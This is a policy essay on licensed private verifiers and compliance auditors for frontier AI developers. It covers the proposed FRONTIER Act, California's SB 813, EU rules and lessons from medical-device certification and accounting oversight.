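Competition could make the checks better. If one verifier needs ten weeks to find the holes in a developer's safeguards, and another builds software that finds the same holes in three, developers will prefer the faster one, and the slower one will have to catch up. A government department has less reason to improve, because its clients can't leave. The sponsors of the main federal bills make a similar argument. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, calls private verifiers "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

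But a developer would also like a verifier that takes three weeks because it checks less. Competition rewards the better verifier only if the government can tell the two apart in step 4. It can do this when failures are common, but a careless verifier's clients could easily go ten years without a catastrophe. The government would have to judge verifiers by near misses, repeated tests or flaws it had planted itself.

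### Licensed certifiers in medicine

Europe has used licensed private certifiers for medical devices since the 1990s. A manufacturer chooses and pays a certifier, called a "notified body", that a national authority has approved. For years the French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, kept certifying its quality system. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. Two years later, undercover reporters made up a faulty hip implant and found some certifiers willing to approve it.

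The EU then required unannounced visits and made every medical device certifier, known as a "notified body", qualify again under stricter rules. The number of notified bodies fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 40 by early 2023, and the EU had to postpone its deadlines because too few were left to do the work.

An AI regulator would face this problem much sooner. If there were only three licensed verifiers, revoking one licence would remove a third of them, so the regulator might well let a bad one keep its licence. US prosecutors were in a similar position in 2005, when KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. They agreed not to take the firm to trial, and many people thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving the country with only three large accounting firms.

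### From California to Congress

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was the first serious attempt to put the idea into law. As introduced, it let the state's attorney general approve private bodies called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Developers didn't have to use them, but a developer that earned a certificate from one would get a legal defence if someone sued it over an injury or property damage caused by its AI.

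This would give developers a reason to volunteer, but the developer with the most to fear from lawsuits would also gain the most from an undeserved certificate. People harmed by that developer could then lose their case because of a bad audit they had no part in. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

In June 2026 two members of the US House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* singles out the draft's rules on frontier models as the most important part for many companies. The Commerce Department's CAISI would license IVOs, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A licensed IVO would carry out one combined "audit and assessment" of each large developer, checking whether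 the developer obeyed the law and whether its safety plans were good enough.

The draft drew objections from several sides, including NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, which told the Examiner that the "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. The rules on transparency and audits would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If a new auditing firm took a year to hire staff and get a licence, the law would have guaranteed it only two years of customers.

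After seven weeks of collecting comments, Trahan and Obernolte turned the draft's Commerce Department provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House sent it to committee on 23 July as H.R. 9925 (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). Nat Purser of AVERI, who had had concerns about the June draft, called the new bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement also posted there. She praised its audit provisions and its narrower limits on state laws. AVERI exists to promote audits, so it was likely to welcome a bill that requires them, but the bill does improve on the June draft.

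### Two kinds of review

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) splits the combined review into two jobs. Both start from the developer's "frontier AI framework", its written plan for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor checks whether the developer follows the plan, and a licensed verifier judges whether the plan and the developer's other precautions are good enough.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to release a model only if its filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous questions about pathogens. The auditor would check that the developer ran the test and got that result. The verifier would ask whether 99 per cent is enough, whether the test used the right questions, and what happens if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter. A developer could pass the audit and still get a terrible report from the verifier.

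| | Compliance auditor | Licensed verifier (IVO) |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers need one | Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Licence | None, but the auditor must have demonstrated competence | From a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
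| Frequency | Every year | Continuing work, with a report at least every six months |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy within 30 days | The developer and the Under Secretary at the same time; the developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days |
| Access | All information reasonably necessary, though the developer can restrict note-taking and copying | The same, with security rules that must be "narrowly tailored" |
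| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay can't depend on the findings | Must show independence from the whole AI industry, under rules the Under Secretary would write |

Both duties apply only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and that meet the thresholds for both revenue and spending. A company that spent $20 billion on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would therefore need neither an auditor nor a verifier, even though the bill is meant to cover models that companies use only internally. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but couldn't lower them.

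The verifier's work would go through these steps:

1. A would-be verifier sends the Under Secretary a plan with its proposed tests, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. The Under Secretary grants a licence only if the applicant is independent and every part of the plan is adequate.
2. A developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier must report any serious limit on what it could see.
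3. The verifier reports weaknesses and recommends fixes. The person in charge signs the report.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer has to pass the opinion on to the Under Secretary.
5. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must report that within seven days. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can order the company to stop developing or using it.

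METR and Transluce would have much stronger rights under these rules than under their contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI. An official would get each report at the same time as the company, and officials could challenge redactions that seemed too broad.

### How safe is safe enough?

The bill is much weaker on the outcome verifiers are supposed to check. Precautions are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

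Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and might contribute to a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. If a verifier simply compared expected values, the model would pass as long as the yearly chance of that pandemic was below

$20 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.02, or 1 in 50.

Few people would accept a 1 in 60 chance of a pandemic every year in exchange for a better chatbot. The bill doesn't require verifiers to count benefits in dollars, so a verifier could be much stricter. But another could allow that much risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of a disaster. A developer would have good reason to hire the more optimistic one.

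Hadfield and Clark's system depends on the government setting a clear target and letting private firms compete over how to reach it. The FRONTIER Act would let private firms define much of the target as well as decide how to reach it, unless the Under Secretary's rules made the target more precise.

### Payment and penalties

The developer would choose, and presumably pay, both its auditor and its verifier. The ban on tying an auditor's pay to its findings would stop the crudest abuses, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. In Gujarat, auditors' reports became much more honest after factories could no longer choose their auditors. The bill would also require each verifier to be independent of the AI industry, which might supply nearly all its income, but it leaves the Under Secretary to work out how. Congress's auditors at the GAO would report every year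 on the number of verifiers and whether they were really independent.

A developer that broke the rules would pay up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. A violation lasting a year would cost up to $365 million, about half a per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The US Attorney General could sue for the money, and so could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive developers' reports, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Letting states sue is a sensible precaution, because a president friendly with a company couldn't protect it from every state.

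The fines cover developers that don't follow their own framework, refuse access, hide reports or lie in them. They don't clearly cover a developer that tells its verifier it won't make the recommended changes. The Under Secretary's rules could make some of those changes compulsory, and the Commerce Secretary could step in if the danger was imminent. Otherwise the developer would mostly face bad publicity.

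Verifiers would have more to lose, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe. The verifier could keep its licence only by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This is close to the incentive that worked best in Bova and colleagues' model, where careless auditors had to give their payment back. The rule could also make verifiers recommend far too many fixes, because an extra recommendation takes little effort and might save their licence later. But a little excess caution may help offset a verifier's incentive to please the developer that pays it.

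The licence matters more because victims could rarely sue. The bill protects licensed verifiers from claims over catastrophes unless someone can prove, with "clear and convincing evidence", that wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. Brundage and colleagues wanted to protect auditors who act in good faith and follow best practices, but the FRONTIER Act would also protect careless ones. Some protection is reasonable because one large claim could bankrupt a small verifier, but this seems too generous.

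The duty to hire a verifier would also start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Existing developers would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first one with room for a client was licensed. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the rules would be due around the end of June. Even if the first licence came the same day, developers would have until the middle of 2028. If no organisation ever qualified, the duty would never begin. The yearly compliance audits don't depend on licences and would start a year after the bill passed.

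### The revised bill, and what the companies want

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support has some significance, because the bill would force it to open its records to a verifier it couldn't simply dismiss. But the bill would let developers hire their auditors, as would OpenAI's own proposal for federal rules, so OpenAI would give up little on this important point.

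Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws, but still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. The bill has lost its leading Republican, Obernolte, who is still talking to Trahan but has not formally joined the new version. The bill's main rivals in Congress are the MONITOR Act, which also relies on IVOs, and the SAFE AI Act, which would have government evaluators do the testing.

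The lack of binding standards will disappoint many of the groups that want audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups called government-set standards a minimum requirement in their September letter to the Senate. They have a point, because a verifier with no fixed standard has to rely on its own opinion, and the developer can look for another verifier with a different opinion.

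Anthropic has drafted a much looser alternative, which it had been showing to lawmakers before Politico published it in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording wasn't precise enough and promised to rewrite it. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already is.

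This was an odd position for Anthropic, because Clark had helped invent the licensing idea and the company's policy framework had called for licensing in June.

There is a decent argument for doing without licences at first. Licensing tends to shrink a profession, as Raji and colleagues warn, and there are already very few AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require a licence for compliance audits. But deciding whether a company's promises are good enough to prevent a catastrophe takes much more judgement than checking whether it kept them. Without licences, a government would have no easy way to remove a verifier whose judgement was terrible.

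### What Illinois, Virginia and the EU already have

Illinois is the only US state known to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its law, passed by the legislature by early June 2026, requires leading developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety plans. This is similar to the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit, but the Illinois law has no equivalent of the verifier's job. The frontier laws in California and New York don't require audits, according to DLA Piper's comparison of the three. Virginia has passed a law about IVOs, but it only gives instructions to state officials and puts no duties on developers.

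The June draft in Congress had a section on the "federalization" of state laws about AI model development, which could have ended Illinois's audits before they had properly started. The revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws alone, which would let Congress see how the audits work in Illinois before it settles on a national system.

The EU relies on its code of practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign the chapter on safety and security promise to have qualified, independent outsiders test any model that could pose a systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, and proper security for confidential information. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused to sign any part of the code.

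A developer can skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe as another model that has already gone through the whole process, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and failed to find one. For the search, the code suggests a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

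Twenty business days is only four weeks, and a developer could make its search for an evaluator more likely to fail by offering poor access or demanding a long confidentiality agreement. The excuse that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator is less convincing than it was in 2025, now that METR, Apollo Research and others have worked inside the companies. The EU's AI Office could weaken the excuse further by keeping its own list of qualified evaluators and asking a developer why it hadn't contacted them.

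The code and the FRONTIER Act would both suspend a duty when there aren't enough evaluators. Under the code, the developer searches for evaluators and decides whether the search has failed. The government would control when the duty starts under the bill, because it issues the licences. The bill's arrangement seems better, since an official who wants the system to work has no reason to overlook a good applicant.

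### Who would check the verifiers?

A licence shows that a verifier had a good plan when it applied. Someone still has to check its work afterwards, as the PCAOB does for accountants. The FRONTIER Act gives this task mostly to the Under Secretary, who could order a new assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings. These assessments would resemble the repeat readings in Gujarat, but the Under Secretary would not have to order any.

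Brundage and colleagues would leave such checks to the separate, PCAOB-style oversight body that they propose.

The small size of the market would help an oversight board. The PCAOB can look at only a sample of the thousands of company audits that accountants do each year. If all six signatories of the White House accord had to hire verifiers, the FRONTIER Act would produce at least 12 reports a year. A board could read every report, interview the verifier, and repeat the most important tests. It could also compare how different verifiers had judged similar safeguards, which would expose some of the lenient verifiers.

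*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, by David Manheim and his co-authors, makes a different case for a board. It argues that publishing more audit standards can do harm, because AI changes quickly and companies end up with inconsistent documents that nobody follows. It calls for a permanent board that keeps revising its standards and covers the whole process of developing a model as well as the finished product. It also argues that industry-led audits lack credibility.

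Their objection is a serious problem for the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, because the three companies would write the standards and certify the auditors. It matters less for a fund that only collects the companies' money and leaves the standards to others. People who distrust AI companies may not trust the fund either, but they could at least see that the companies hadn't written the standards.

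A public board would struggle to hire people who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies, because there are few of them. It would also depend on politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, and the plan failed only because it broke the Senate's rules for budget bills. The PCAOB had inspected auditors for more than 20 years, and a new board for AI would be at risk too.

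### Could an oversight board supervise a consortium?

In principle, an oversight board could supervise a consortium of AI companies as well as individual auditors. It would need more power than the PCAOB has, because the PCAOB inspects auditors and doesn't run the process companies use to choose them. For a levy fund, the board would have to approve the audit criteria, see how the fund picked auditors for each job, and hear complaints from auditors who thought they lost work because of a harsh report. A company expelled by the consortium would also need somewhere to appeal. The SEC already does something similar when it reviews FINRA's rules and penalties.

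The board's best leverage would be its power to decide which audits count. If the law required every developer to have an audit, the board could reject audits from a badly run consortium, and the consortium's members would then have to pay for new ones. International accounting standards became independent of the accounting profession after the SEC made much the same threat.

The FRONTIER Act would need some changes to allow this. A consortium that employed its own inspectors would be unlikely to get them licensed, because AI companies would be paying their salaries and the bill requires independence from the industry. A levy fund that paid licensed verifiers would fit better. But the bill requires each developer to retain its own verifier, so Congress would have to let developers meet this requirement by accepting whichever verifier the fund assigned.

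Without a law, a board could supervise a consortium only if the consortium agreed. The companies might well agree at the start, when they want people to trust the new body, but they could withdraw their consent after the board's first harsh report.
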